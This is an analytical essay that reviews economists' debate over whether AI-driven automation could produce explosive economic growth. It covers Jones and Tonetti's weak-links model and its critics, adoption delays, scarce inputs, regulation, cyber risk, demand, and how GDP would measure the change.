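### How growth can still explode

To simulate the future, Jones and Tonetti add research, which uses a share of output and makes machines better at every task. Better machines take over more tasks, which raises output and pays for more research. One simulation assumes that past trends continue throughout the economy. The other assumes that machines everywhere improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry. These are the March results:

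| | Past trends continue | Whole economy resembles the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' annual lead over people | 3.6 percentage points | 9.5 percentage points |
| Growth at the start, in 2020 | 2% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% by 2075 | Above 6% by 2030, almost 10% by 2040 |
| Income per person in 2060 | 13% above its old trend | Infinite, unless some tasks always need people |

Infinite income is impossible, so the last entry shows only that the model stops working as growth accelerates. The second simulation also starts with growth at about twice the actual American rate. Jones and Tonetti regard the two simulations as extremes and expect an outcome between them.

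Jones and Tonetti have changed their results several times. In their January draft, they emphasised a very slow acceleration, with output 4 percent above trend by 2040 and 19 percent above by 2060. In *Past Automation and Future AI*, a summary of their February talk, Balsinde (2026) described explosive growth after a 75-year delay. In March, the computer-industry simulation brought the possible date of the explosion forward to around 2060. By May, Jones was presenting a version of that simulation with growth of 13 percent in 2040. Jones and Tonetti published the paper as a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper in November 2026, still under the subtitle "How Weak Links Tame the Growth Explosion", although weak links only delay the explosion in the fast simulation.

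In Jones and Tonetti's model, whether growth explodes depends partly on whether machines eventually do every task. If they do, growth accelerates without limit. If 3 percent of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which the two economists set at 0.5 percent a year by introspection. If past trends continue, the two outcomes look almost identical for about 75 years, so economists could not distinguish them using growth figures from the next few decades.

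In an intermediate case, the share of human tasks shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. The outcome then depends on the strength of the feedback between output, research and automation, which Jones and Tonetti call Φ (phi). It is approximately

Φ ≈ (h + x/(1 − σ)) / g

where h is the annual improvement in people's work, x is the share of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, and g is the initial growth of total output. Above 1, growth explodes. With h at 0.5 percent, x at 1.7 percent, σ at 0.3 and g at 3 percent, Φ is almost exactly 1. At the computer industry's rate of automation it is about 2.

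Past automation came very close to the model's threshold. The full model gives a Φ of 0.95 if past trends continue, and even that implies growth of 19 percent a year in the very long run. A value of 0.90 would imply 9 percent. These figures describe an economy centuries away, and small errors in the inputs would change them greatly.

Even if Φ crosses the threshold of 1, an explosion could be centuries away. In a simplified version of the model, the number of years until output becomes infinite is 1/((Φ − 1)g₀), where g₀ is the initial growth rate of income per person. If growth starts at 2 percent, that takes 50 years when Φ is 2 and 500 years when Φ is 1.1. An economist can therefore accept that growth will eventually explode without expecting it to happen this century.

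Jones expects AI to change the economy profoundly within a generation. He thinks growth could exceed 5 percent if AI eventually removes almost every weak link. On 30 June 2026 he took leave from Stanford to become a paid employee of Anthropic, which had approached him after he finished his article.

### If AI can do every task

Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post about a talk by Jones, replies that human labour can't be a bottleneck in an economy that no longer needs it. The post accepts much of the model but forecasts robots able to do general human work by about 2030, and growth of at least 30 percent by 2040. Once such robots exist, it argues, the elasticity between human and machine tasks stops mattering.

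Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep some tasks for at least several decades, including comforting a confused dementia patient at night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and negotiating a delicate business deal. The blogger behind Bayesian Investor expects AI to outperform people by about 2030 at any of these tasks that economic growth requires. The two sides therefore disagree much more about how soon robots will be able to do such work than about production functions.

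The optimists' best evidence is the speed of recent progress. In mid-2024, according to the evaluation group METR, AI could complete software tasks that take a person about 11 minutes, with a 50% success rate. By mid-2026, it could complete 12-hour tasks at the same rate. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, depending on the sector, so they contain almost none of this progress. But METR measures the length of the tasks AI can complete, not the share of the economy's costs that similar tasks account for. AI could progress from 12-hour to 12-month software projects and still be unable to do physical work such as rewiring a house.

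*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) uses economist Pascual Restrepo's definition, under which a task is a bottleneck if output can't grow without limit unless the amount of the task, or the value of one more unit of it, also does. With unlimited computing power, human labour persists if at least one essential physical task can't be automated. With limited computing power, it can persist merely because automating the task costs too much.

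This makes full automation hard to achieve, but explosive growth may not require it. With an elasticity of 0.5, AI that automated tasks making up 90 percent of costs over 15 years would add 16.6 percent a year, even if it never automated the rest. Full automation would not guarantee explosive growth either, since machines would still have to build more machines quickly and might run short of energy or land.

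### If AI changes the model itself

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, agrees that Jones and Tonetti's approach is a reasonable way to study past automation, but doubts that it will persuade anyone who expects fast growth. Economists could have built much the same model ten years ago, and its parameters come from decades in which no general AI existed. Coey was responding to the January draft, before Jones and Tonetti published the computer-industry simulation, but most of the criticisms apply to both versions.

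The most persuasive criticism of the bottleneck argument concerns the direction of research. In the model, new ideas improve machines at all tasks in fixed proportions, but in practice firms would have strong reasons to work on the bottlenecks. Baumol's cost disease strengthens those reasons, because a firm can earn more by automating a remaining task as that task becomes more expensive. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, doubling the output of a task that makes up 90 percent of costs would raise total output by about 82 percent, which would justify an enormous effort. The task might still be hard to automate, but researchers would be unlikely to keep improving software while childcare or construction held back the rest of the economy.

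Coey also doubts that AI would leave the research process unchanged. AI might help scientists find and combine earlier work, so that each discovery made the next one easier instead of harder. In Jones and Tonetti's model, this would raise the parameter φ, which they set at −2 to reflect how much harder ideas have become to find. Raising φ alone to −1 would increase Φ from 0.95 to about 1.4, so growth would eventually explode. By the simplified formula, however, this would take more than a century from a starting growth rate of 2 percent.

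Another proposal is to add digital workers to the model, as a form of labour that people can accumulate through investment. This would change less than it seems, because people can already accumulate the model's machines, which can completely replace human workers at any task the machines can do cheaply enough. Digital workers would speed growth only if they could do the tasks that other machines do badly, so the disagreement is still about what AI will be able to do.

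Coey's point about joint work is stronger. Jones and Tonetti treat people and machines as alternatives within each task. In their model, if a nurse uses AI to plan visits, the planning counts as an automated task and the nurse gets no better at the rest of the job. But AI may help people do the very tasks that hold output back. The assumption matters most when some tasks always need people, because long-run growth then equals the rate at which people improve at those tasks. If AI raised that rate from 0.5 to 3 percent a year, long-run growth would be 3 percent.

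Coey adds that the model can't represent AI that speeds up AI research specifically, because it treats all ideas as a single stock. Davidson and colleagues separate software, chips and other technologies, but combine tasks with an elasticity of substitution of 1. Coey quotes the economists' saying that it takes a model to beat a model, and concedes that suggesting extensions is much easier than building them.

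The elasticity of substitution between labour and AI may also change as AI spreads. In *AI, scale and task-based theories of automation*, Lashkari, Li and colleagues model the fixed cost of training AI for each task and apply the model to computer vision. They find that the elasticity starts above 1 and later falls below 1. A high elasticity measured early would therefore not rule out strong bottlenecks later.

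Other work suggests that bottlenecks need not reduce machines' importance. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models an economy in which machines improve as they accumulate data. When tasks are poor substitutes for one another, better machines reduce the share of income going to the tasks they already do, but they also spread to new tasks. The second effect is stronger in this model, so capital's share of income rises.

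Growth models that omit a bottleneck can also err in either direction, as a speaker on Epoch AI's podcast Epoch After Hours pointed out. The forecast may be too high because the bottleneck could limit future growth. But it may be too low if the bottleneck held back growth in the past, since relieving it could then bring a larger gain than one would expect from the historical data.

### Goods that people want from people

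Some work would remain human even if a machine could do it perfectly, because buyers care who does it. Jones's examples are the arts, music and sport. A robot that played football better than any person would not automatically attract the fans who watch people play. Because better AI can't remove this bottleneck, it is the best answer to the claim that AI will do everything.

The strength of the bottleneck depends on how much people spend on goods that only humans can provide. Suppose the supply of these goods stayed fixed while everything else became free, and the elasticity of substitution between the two was 0.5. If human-only goods started at 5 percent of spending, output could grow at most 20-fold, which is 22 percent a year if spread over 15 years. If they started at 30 percent, it could grow only 3.3-fold, or 8.4 percent a year over the same period. Concerts and professional sport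 alone are therefore unlikely to prevent a period of explosive growth, but care, teaching, therapy and hospitality could if most customers insisted on being served by people.

Customers might instead switch from human services to cheaper machine services. Recordings made music almost free, and people now hear far more recorded music than live music, though they still pay for concerts. If the elasticity of substitution between human and machine services were 2, a tenfold rise in the relative price of the human version would cut relative spending on it to a tenth of its earlier level. Human-only goods would then become a small luxury sector and do little to slow economic growth.

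Nordhaus found that American spending shifted slightly towards goods whose production improved more slowly. This suggests that consumers substitute poorly between goods on average, but that the resulting drag on growth has been small. However, his categories did not separate out the services that people want from other people, and for most of these services, no one has yet offered a machine that does them equally well.

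If demand for human services remained strong, the result would probably not feel like stagnation to most people. Income would increasingly go to those who provided these services, and they could buy everything else for almost nothing. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations in which some tasks are never automated, labour's share of income eventually approaches 100 percent.

### Tasks protected by law

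Legislators can also create bottlenecks by requiring a licensed person to prescribe a drug, fly a plane or decide a court case. Such rules apply even when customers would prefer a machine. If laws reserved tasks worth 10 percent of costs for people and everything else became free, output could rise to at most ten times its starting level, assuming an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5.

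Governments can remove legal protection, unlike customers' preferences, and doing so becomes more valuable as the rest of the economy grows. In the same example, allowing machines to do half of the protected tasks would double output. That gives governments a strong incentive to allow it, which supports Davidson's argument that regions permitting automation would outgrow the others.

But the people who decide whether to lift these protections would not necessarily gain from lifting them. Doctors, lawyers and public employees would have more to lose as their protected work became better paid, and they might lobby harder to keep the protection. Many protected services are also hard to import, so a country could not easily get machine judges or surgeons from a less restrictive neighbour. Laws could therefore plausibly delay explosive growth by years or decades, but they are a weak reason to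 expect a permanent limit everywhere.

### What to measure

Several measurements could distinguish a future with strong bottlenecks from one approaching explosive growth:

| Quantity | If bottlenecks stay strong | On the way to explosive growth | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year | Around 2% | About 7.5 to 12% | 1.7% in private business since 1950; 4.2% in computers |
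| Elasticity of substitution between tasks | Around 0.2 or 0.3 | Higher, or offset by faster automation | Uncertain; 0.3 to about 1 between capital and labour |
| Annual improvement in people's work at the remaining tasks | Around 0.5% | Several percent, with AI's help | Assumed, not measured |
| Spending on human-only services | Rising share | Small or falling share | Not measured separately |

The first row uses Aghion, Jones and Jones's long-run formula for growth from automation. Growth of 15 percent requires machines to take over 7.5 percent of the remaining tasks each year if σ is 0.5, 10.5 percent if it is 0.3 and 12 percent if it is 0.2. Even the computer industry's rate, 4.2 percent, has been well below all of these. Researchers could track this rate by recording which tasks firms hand over entirely to machines and how much those tasks cost, which would be far more reliable than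 asking a chatbot about the 1950s.

Disruptions can help measure the elasticity of substitution between tasks, because scarcity does the most damage when tasks substitute poorly for one another. Neely (2026), in *Automation gains are bounded. Automation failures are not*, reports an example from Jones and Tonetti's latest results. A tenfold improvement in tasks worth 1 percent of GDP raises output by less than 1 percent, but a tenfold deterioration in the same tasks immediately cuts output by 68 percent. The formula gives that loss at an elasticity of 0.2, but a loss of only 8 percent at 0.5. Comparing these predictions with actual failures in transport, power or payments would show which value is more realistic in the short run. People find substitutes over time, however, so the elasticity over 15 years is probably higher than during an outage.

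Labour's share of income is a less useful early sign than it seems. It would eventually fall to zero under full automation and rise towards 100 percent if certain tasks permanently required people. But Jones and Tonetti's model can produce accelerating growth with a nearly constant labour share if some human tasks always remain while their number keeps shrinking. The prices of particular human services, and how much of them people still buy when good machine versions exist, would be better evidence of which tasks will remain scarce.

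## Adoption delays, scarce inputs and weak demand

AI could become able to do almost any task long before output caught up, because firms would still have to reorganise, build power stations and factories, and find buyers for what the machines made. Moll and Imas base their doubts about explosive growth on delays and shortages like these. They believe an explosion in AI capabilities has already begun, but they consider economic growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and make no claim about 2080 or 2100.

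The 4 to 5 percent growth they find more reasonable would still leave the economy between a third and a half larger after 15 years than 2 percent growth would. They describe the uncertainty as enormous and don't call the figure a forecast, though Moll has bet $40,000 against growth of 15 percent by 2033, according to Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026).

In their view, double-digit growth requires five conditions to hold together. The right-hand column gives a simple way in which growth could fall short if each one failed:

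| Condition | What could happen without it |
|---|---|
| Fast automation across the whole economy | A few industries race ahead while the rest grow at the old pace |
| Continued high spending on what machines produce | Spending shifts to goods that still need people or scarce materials |
| Buyers for the output, and firms that invest to produce it | Firms leave machines idle or never build them |
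| No AI-driven cyber incidents that destroy economic value | Attacks halt production, or firms stop trusting AI with important systems |
| Explosive progress in technology from automated research | Growth slows once existing technology has spread |

### Whether growth needs all five conditions

A list like this can make an outcome look less likely than it is. If each of the five conditions had a 70 percent chance of holding, and all were independent, the chance that all five held would be 17 percent. If they always held or failed together, it would be 70 percent.

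Economy-wide automation and automated research both depend on how capable AI becomes, so a world with one is likely to have the other. Investors will also pay more for machines that can do whole jobs. If machines could produce nearly everything, there would be fewer scarce goods for spending to shift towards. Cyber security is an exception, because AI that is better at research is probably also better at breaking into computers.

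A year or two of double-digit growth may not require all five of Moll and Imas's conditions. Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario and *GATE* both produce such growth even though automated research does little for technology outside computing. A boom can come from spreading existing AI quickly and building the equipment to run it. The five conditions are more convincing as requirements for fast growth that lasts.

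Automated research may be close in the AI industry. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #193*, Anthropic warned prospective shareholders that AI might "imminently" bring dramatically faster progress, as defined in the company's safety policy. But faster progress in AI would not necessarily mean faster progress in medicine or construction, where researchers often have to wait for physical experiments.

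### Nine objections and their odds

Erdil and Besiroglu reached a more favourable view of explosive growth in their 2023 review, which they revised in 2024. They examined nine objections and judged how likely each was to prevent explosive growth:

| Objection | Chance that it prevents explosive growth |
|---|---|
| Regulation slows the development or use of AI | 10–33% |
| Land, energy or other inputs stay scarce | 10–33% |
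| Automation happens slowly | 10–33% |
| Developers can't make AI reliable or safe enough to use widely | 10–33% |
| GDP statistics miss the growth | 10–33% |
| Research is harder than expected | 1–10% |
| People prefer goods made by people | 1–10% |
| Earlier technologies did not speed up growth | 1–10% |
| Physical laws limit output | 1–10% |

If the objections were independent, the chance that none of them succeeded would be between 9 and 57 percent. If each of the stronger objections had a 20 percent chance of succeeding and each of the weaker ones 5 percent, it would be 27 percent. Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance higher, at about 50 percent, because they expect the objections to succeed or fail together. If large numbers of AI workers are very good at solving problems, they will find ways around many bottlenecks at once. If they are less useful, investment will be smaller, automation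 slower and restrictions easier to maintain.

In their introduction, Erdil and Besiroglu give even odds that widespread automation and explosive growth will both happen this century. In their conclusion, they give even odds of explosive growth if AI able to replace human workers arrives. The nine judgments support the conditional version, and Erdil and Besiroglu refer readers to other work on the arrival of such AI. They also call any conditional probability below 20 percent unreasonably low. Clancy's 10 to 20 percent was at or below that limit, though that estimate was for a whole decade of such growth.

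The probabilities are personal judgments, and some of the reasoning behind them is loose. Erdil and Besiroglu consider a case in which people must still do a quarter of tasks and tasks substitute poorly for one another. When discussing unreliable AI, they say this could plausibly prevent explosive growth, but when discussing goods that people want other people to provide, they say the same figures would allow it. Output rises about eightfold in both cases, which is growth of 30 percent a year if it takes eight years but only 7 percent if it takes 30.

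### The date and the eventual rate

Moll and Imas make a claim about the years up to about 2041, while Erdil and Besiroglu consider the whole century, so both pairs could be right.

In 2025 Erdil and Besiroglu left Epoch AI and founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. They told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, an investor in the company, that they still expected explosive growth, but not soon. Erdil thought AI would be able to do everything a remote worker does by around 2045, and Besiroglu expected it about five years earlier. They reasoned that AI had gained a major new ability roughly every three years, over a period in which developers increased the computing power used for training by a factor of a billion or more. They thought AI still needed several more abilities, such as staying coherent over long projects, but that developers could increase computing power only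 by another factor of a thousand to ten thousand before the cost became a large share of world output.

They also rejected the idea that a sudden explosion of intelligence would drive the change. Besiroglu likened that idea to calling the industrial revolution a "horsepower explosion". Steam power mattered, but so did changes in farming, transport, law, finance and where people lived. Moll and Imas make a similar point, that capabilities alone are not enough, but Besiroglu expects the other changes to happen and to produce explosive growth.

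Delays in reaching full automation may have little effect on how fast the economy grows afterwards. *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025) reports two of Korinek and Suh's simulations, in which growth rises to about 18 percent a year if full automation takes 20 years and 19 percent, enough to double output every four years, if it takes five. Once machines do everything in this model, growth depends on how quickly machines can make more machines and how much people save. Anyone disputing the eventual rate has to show that one of these would stay low, or that automation would never be complete.

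### How long adoption takes

The usual precedent for slow adoption is electricity. The first commercial power station opened in 1882, but electricity did not overtake steam as the main source of horsepower in the American economy until 1920, as Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* points out. At first, many factory owners replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor, which saved little. Larger gains came after they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory. Computers followed a similar pattern. The microprocessor went on sale in 1971, but American productivity growth did not pick up until the mid-1990s.

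If AI eventually raised output tenfold and took as long to spread as electricity did, it would add about 6 percent a year to output for 38 years. That would transform the economy, but growth would stay well below the explosive range.

AI has reached users much faster than electricity did, because people already had computers, phones and internet connections. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of weekly users within three years of its release. But using a chatbot for part of a job is more like installing the single large motor than redesigning the factory. In August 2026, Acemoglu still saw little evidence of wide adoption outside coding. Erdil similarly argued that a machine that booked flights and hotels would not replace travel agents, because they spend only a small part of their time on bookings.

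There are also reasons to expect the redesign itself to go faster this time. Unlike electric motors, AI can write the software and instructions firms need to use it. New firms can organise themselves around AI from the start and take customers from older ones. These advantages are greatest for work done on computers and smallest in hospitals, building sites and government offices, where reorganisation depends on equipment, staff and law. Conversable Economist adds that organisational and political change can itself be a weak link.

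Delay could also concentrate growth towards the end of the transition instead of lowering it throughout. Suppose machines take over 1 percent of today's tasks every year, people move to the tasks that remain, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5. If AI can do unlimited work on the tasks it takes over, automation adds 2 percent a year to growth at first, 4 percent after 50 years and 20 percent after 90. Growth speeds up because each newly automated task is a larger share of the tasks people still do, which limit output. Erdil and Besiroglu therefore argue that even slow automation should end in explosive growth if it is eventually completed.

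Their argument depends on the last tasks being no slower to automate than the first. If machines take over fewer tasks each year, as in the model by Aghion, Jones and Jones, growth can stay steady. Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge that robotics is the most obvious reason the last tasks might take longer.

They doubt that automation will take long enough to prevent explosive growth. They think the transition from AI noticeably affecting the economy to AI being able to do everything could plausibly take at most about 30 to 40 years. If output rose ten-thousandfold over 35 years, growth would average 30 percent a year. If it rose a hundredfold, growth would average only 14 percent, so a transition that long could keep average growth below their threshold.

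### How fast machines could build machines

AI needs much more equipment than earlier software did. In *AI Can Lift Global Growth*, Estevão (2026) compares it to electricity because it requires continuous investment in power grids and hardware. Some economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected this investment to delay growth, because money would go into data centres that would not raise productivity for some time. Building the data centres counts towards GDP, however, so the delay applies more to the later productivity gains than to the construction boom.

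Erdil and Besiroglu estimated how cheap digital workers would have to be for the economy to grow by 30 percent a year without any improvement in technology. They put the cost of hardware with the computing power of a human brain at about $15,000. At that price, investing 20 percent of output would be enough. If the hardware wore out at 30 percent a year, the required share would be about 40 percent, which some East Asian countries have reached. But the brain may perform ten times as many calculations as they assumed. The hardware would then cost $150,000, and people would have to invest everything they produced.

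This objection is mostly about when explosive growth would happen. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a trend in which the price of computing halves every 2.5 years, so hardware that costs $150,000 would cost about $9,000 a decade later. The calculation leaves out the price of robot bodies, which physical work such as bricklaying would also require.

*The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates how fast physical production could grow, using official US input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others. The tables help trace everything needed to produce a machine, including the steel, the power and the equipment that made the steel. The paper finds that a fully automated economy using today's production methods could double in about a year. This is an upper limit on growth, because it assumes that the economy concentrates on the industries that matter most for copying itself.

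Construction takes time as well as materials. Suppose an automated economy would double every year if new plants began production as soon as investors paid for them. If construction takes T years, the plants that open today are those that investors could afford T years ago, when the economy was smaller. The continuous growth rate g then satisfies

g × e^(gT) = 0.69

which gives these annual rates:

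| Time from payment to production | Annual growth | A project that took about this long |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | |
| 4 months | 77% | xAI's first data centre in Memphis, in an existing building |
| 1 year | 56% | |
| 3.5 years | 31% | TSMC's first chip factory in Arizona |
| 10 years | 16% | The Vogtle 3 nuclear reactor in Georgia |

By this calculation, ordinary construction times make annual doublings implausible, but they don't rule out growth of 30 percent. If people also consumed half of output instead of investing it, a delay of 3.5 years would reduce growth to 20 percent. Robots that could copy themselves in months would not avoid these delays, because they would need chips and power from plants that take longer to build. But construction could be faster if investors chose gas or solar power over nuclear, and if automated crews worked day and night.

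Scarce land and energy could stop growth later. According to Erdil and Besiroglu, cities and other built-up areas cover about 1.5 percent of the world's habitable land, and energy use could rise about a thousandfold before it matched the sunlight reaching Earth. If the economy needed proportionally more land as it grew, it could expand 67-fold before running out of habitable land. At 30 percent growth a year, that would take 16 years. So even a strict land limit could allow more than a decade of explosive growth, though few people would want all that land built over.

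The economy might run into other limits much sooner. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* quotes the historian Ian Morris, who argues that even a century of 3.5 percent growth would require profound changes. That growth would make the economy about 30 times larger, and the world doesn't have enough of the resources it now uses to produce that much. At 30 percent growth, people would have only 13 years to find substitutes and build the mines and factories to supply them.

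Erdil and Besiroglu also tried to estimate the chance of an unforeseen bottleneck from history. Growth has become about 30 times faster since farming began and has met one major new bottleneck, when population stopped rising with output. A simple statistical rule applied to this record gives a 40 percent chance of another bottleneck before growth speeds up another tenfold, though one past case is very little evidence. They settled on a lower probability, partly because replacing human workers with machines could produce a burst of growth before the bottleneck took effect.

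### Regulation

Governments could limit the training of large models, forbid AI from doing certain jobs or use copyright law to keep data from developers. Limits on training are easiest to enforce while training requires enormous data centres, and get harder to enforce as software improves. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates from computer vision that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves every 9 to 16 months. If language models improved at the same pace, after five years a developer who kept to a fixed legal limit could train a model that would originally have needed 13 to 100 times as much computing power.

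Their historical example is Britain, which from the 1780s to the 1840s tried to keep its industrial technology to itself by restricting the emigration of skilled workers and the export of machinery. People smuggled out machines and blueprints anyway, and Parliament eventually repealed the laws. This is good evidence that a country can't easily keep a profitable technology from its rivals, but weaker evidence about AI regulation, because Britain never tried to stop its own manufacturers from using the machines. Governments have had more success restraining technology at home. Germany, for instance, closed its last nuclear power stations in 2023.

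Erdil and Besiroglu expect AI regulation to resemble nuclear arms control more than the regulation of nuclear power. Arms control has slowed the spread of nuclear weapons without stopping it. The two argue that AI would offer much greater economic gains than nuclear power and might also give a country a military advantage. Competition for these benefits could push governments to permit AI in weapons, factories and laboratories while still keeping it out of courtrooms and clinics.

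The strength of the objection depends on the forecast. A few years of licensing disputes in one country could decide a bet on American growth by 2033. Nearly every large economy would have to delay adoption for decades, while the potential gains kept growing, to prevent explosive growth for the rest of the century.

### Cyber attacks

AI models can now search software for weaknesses nonstop and combine several into one attack. Krugman (2026), in *Azeem Azhar on the Explosion of Hacking and Other AI Issues*, discussed the recent surge in hacking with the technology writer Azeem Azhar, who called it a "Wuhan moment", after the city where the Covid pandemic began. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #192*, wrote that the damage had been limited up to late October because security testers and well-meaning hackers were behind most of the important break-ins. A week later, he reported that hackers had taken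 billions of dollars from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance.

Even thefts of that size hardly affect growth. The American economy produces about $30 trillion a year, and theft transfers money rather than destroying it. To reduce a year's growth by five percentage points, attacks would have to destroy about $1.5 trillion of output, equivalent to shutting down the whole country for 18 days. Attacks that caused the same proportional loss every year would make the economy smaller but would not keep lowering its growth rate. Growth could suffer more if banks, hospitals and power companies, fearing attacks, refused to connect AI to systems that an attacker might take over.

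### Whether anyone would buy the output

If machines replace workers, the workers may no longer be able to afford what the machines produce. Economists have long answered this worry by noting that someone receives the income from every sale, so if wages fall, profits rise, and the owners of the machines can spend or invest the difference.

Imas worked out what would make this answer fail and explained it in an interview, Empiricrafting's *Alex Imas*. In his scenario, automation moves income from workers to owners, who spend less of each additional dollar, so firms foresee weaker sales and cut production. Normally interest rates would then fall until firms borrowed the extra savings and invested them. Output would keep falling only if interest rates couldn't fall far enough, rich people reached a point where they didn't want to buy more, and both the central bank and the government failed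 to restore spending. Imas concluded that AI probably would not reduce growth in this way.

In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, labour's share of income falls by 15 percentage points. If workers spend 90 cents of each dollar and owners of capital spend 60, consumption falls by 4.5 percent of GDP. That would cause a severe recession if nothing replaced the lost spending, but the scenario also requires an investment boom, which the owners' savings would help to pay for.

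Imas also doubts that rich people would stop wanting more. People value some goods because others can't have them, and they compete for status and admiration as well as comfort. These desires could keep spending high, but they might not keep output growing, since producing more of an exclusive good makes it less exclusive.

The opposite danger is too little saving, which lowers output in some models by Seth Benzell, who interviewed Imas. Government policies that encourage consumption would help in the slump that Imas described but would make this problem worse.

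## Whether GDP would record the change

In his review of Davidson's study, Vollrath put the chance of explosive growth in world output near zero, but the chance of explosive growth in productivity at about 20 percent. The difference matters because people who expect machines to outdo humans at everything could disagree with economists about the growth number while expecting much the same world. They often say "30 percent growth" to convey how large the change would be, and economists answer with a forecast of GDP.

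### How statisticians compute real growth

Nobody can add haircuts to computers, so statisticians average their growth rates instead. If good 1 takes a share s₁ of spending and its quantity grows at the rate g₁, and so on for the other goods, real growth is

g = s₁g₁ + s₂g₂ + …

Statisticians update the shares every period and link the results together, which economists call chaining.

American statisticians used to value every year's output at the prices of a single base year. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis explained why it was switching to chaining in a 1995 article, quoted in a comment on the LessWrong essay *What do GDP growth curves really mean*. The old estimates were "highly sensitive to the arbitrary choice of the base year", and a steep fall in computer prices had made the problem urgent.

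Suppose people initially spend 20 percent of their money on computing and 80 percent on care. For ten years, the quantity of computing grows by 58 percent a year, which multiplies it about a hundredfold, while the quantity of care grows by 2 percent a year. The elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5, so each time the quantity of computing doubles relative to care, the ratio of spending on computing to spending on care halves.

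| Year | Quantity of computing | Computing's share of spending | Real growth that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 20% | |
| 1 | 1.6 | 14% | 9.8% |
| 3 | 4 | 6% | 5.5% |
| 5 | 10 | 2.7% | 3.5% |
| 10 | 100 | 0.3% | 2.2% |

Output ends up 52 percent larger, an average growth rate of 4.3 percent a year. For the same quantities, measured growth would be 36 percent a year at the first year's prices and only 2 percent at the final year's prices.

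The chained figure is low because of Baumol's cost disease, but in this example it accurately reflects how much people gain. They gain no more than if both goods had grown by 4.3 percent a year, because extra computing does little to make up for scarce care. Forecasts of a hundredfold increase in computing and of 4 percent economic growth would both have been right. In the Asterisk debate, Clancy expected the same of any sector in which nothing held AI back, unless demand for its products grew dramatically.

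The result depends on demand. With an elasticity of 2, people would shift their spending towards computing, and the same quantities would give growth of 24 percent a year.

### Why the order of events matters

The example assumes that everyone has the same homothetic preferences, meaning that at given prices, rich and poor people divide their spending in the same proportions. Trammell (2026) shows in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* that under these conditions, more real consumption always leaves people better off, and the order in which goods improve makes no difference. But actual preferences aren't homothetic, since a starving person spends a far larger share of their budget on food than Elon Musk does.

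Without those conditions, two economies can start and finish in the same state and record different growth. Suppose some people buy only wine and others only books. Wine lovers begin with 80 percent of all income and end with 20 percent, and the supply of each good rises by 10 percent at some point in between. If the wine supply rises while wine lovers are rich, and the book supply rises after book lovers become rich, each increase adds 8 percent to output and total growth is 16.6 percent. If the order is reversed, each adds only 2 percent and total growth is 4 percent.

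In an interview with Epoch AI, Trammell imagined two histories of the United States from 1950 to 2025 that begin and end identically, down to the atom. In one, the iPhone came out in 1971 and the microwave oven in 2006. Chained growth could differ between the two, and Trammell said that for any growth figure, some possible history would produce it. He concluded that "real GDP is not a quantity". The interviewer, Anson Ho, answered that physicists use quantities that depend on the path taken, such as the work done in moving an object, so this is partly a dispute about words. Still, two forecasters could agree on everything people will own and consume in 2050 and be unable to deduce the growth rate from it.

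### What new goods do to growth

New goods can make people better off while lowering measured growth. In one of Trammell's examples, an economy produces only food, and output grows by 5 percent a year. Then someone invents the string quartet, and the number of performances grows by 1 percent a year. People have as much food as they would have had anyway, and music too. But as food becomes more plentiful, they spend a rising share of their money on music, and measured GDP growth falls from 5 percent towards 1. If the quartets later disappeared, people would be as well off as if quartets had never been invented, but real GDP would be lower than in that case.

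This differs from the usual complaint that statisticians undervalue new products when they first go on sale. Perfect data would not fix it.

AI could invent many such goods. A new good typically starts out rare and expensive, takes a growing share of spending as it gets cheaper, and then a shrinking share once people have plenty. Copies of *The Canterbury Tales*, for example, are already free and unlimited, so readers spend their money on new books. Trammell models an extreme case in which all goods eventually become free and unlimited, yet measured growth never changes, because by the time each one does, people have moved their spending to goods that are still scarce. The model has no tasks that only humans can do, so new goods could hold down measured growth even after full automation, when most versions of the bottleneck argument no longer apply.

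The model proves that this is possible but doesn't show that it is likely. New goods can also grow faster than old ones, as semiconductors did. In the Epoch AI interview, Trammell said it would be "pretty weird" if this effect kept GDP growth near today's rate indefinitely, though he could imagine it keeping growth fairly low for a while as the world became remarkably different. He also accepts that GDP tracks prosperity well between countries and over time within one country. His doubts concern comparisons between possible futures, especially 20 or more years ahead, so they have little bearing on a forecast for 2033.

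### Errors that better data could fix

Moll and Imas note that GDP may miss some of the benefits of AI because of measurement problems. Free online content is the usual example, but the amount GDP has missed so far is small. Nakamura, Samuels and Soloveichik estimated in 2017 that counting this content would have raised measured annual GDP growth in the United States by about 0.03 percentage points between 1995 and 2014.

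A larger error may come from the AI industry itself. Nvidia designs its chips in the United States and has other companies make them. Official statistics miss most of the income it generates in the country, and so understate American growth by about 0.3 percentage points, according to an August 2026 report summarised on Epoch AI's page *Phil Trammell*, which lists his research. The gap could reach 2 points by 2028, which would make 4 percent growth look like 2 percent but would not hide growth of 20 percent.

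### The same food from a tenth of the land

People may also choose to use an invention in ways that leave output unchanged. Commenting on Clancy and Besiroglu's debate, Vollrath argued that "ideas don't have to translate into economic growth to be amazing". He gave the example of farming, where a machine can already use AI to recognise weeds and kill them with a laser. Suppose AI made farmland ten times as productive. Farmers could grow ten times as much food, or grow the same amount on a tenth of the land and free the rest. The second choice would be reasonable, since the world already grows enough food for everyone, but it would add nothing to agricultural output.

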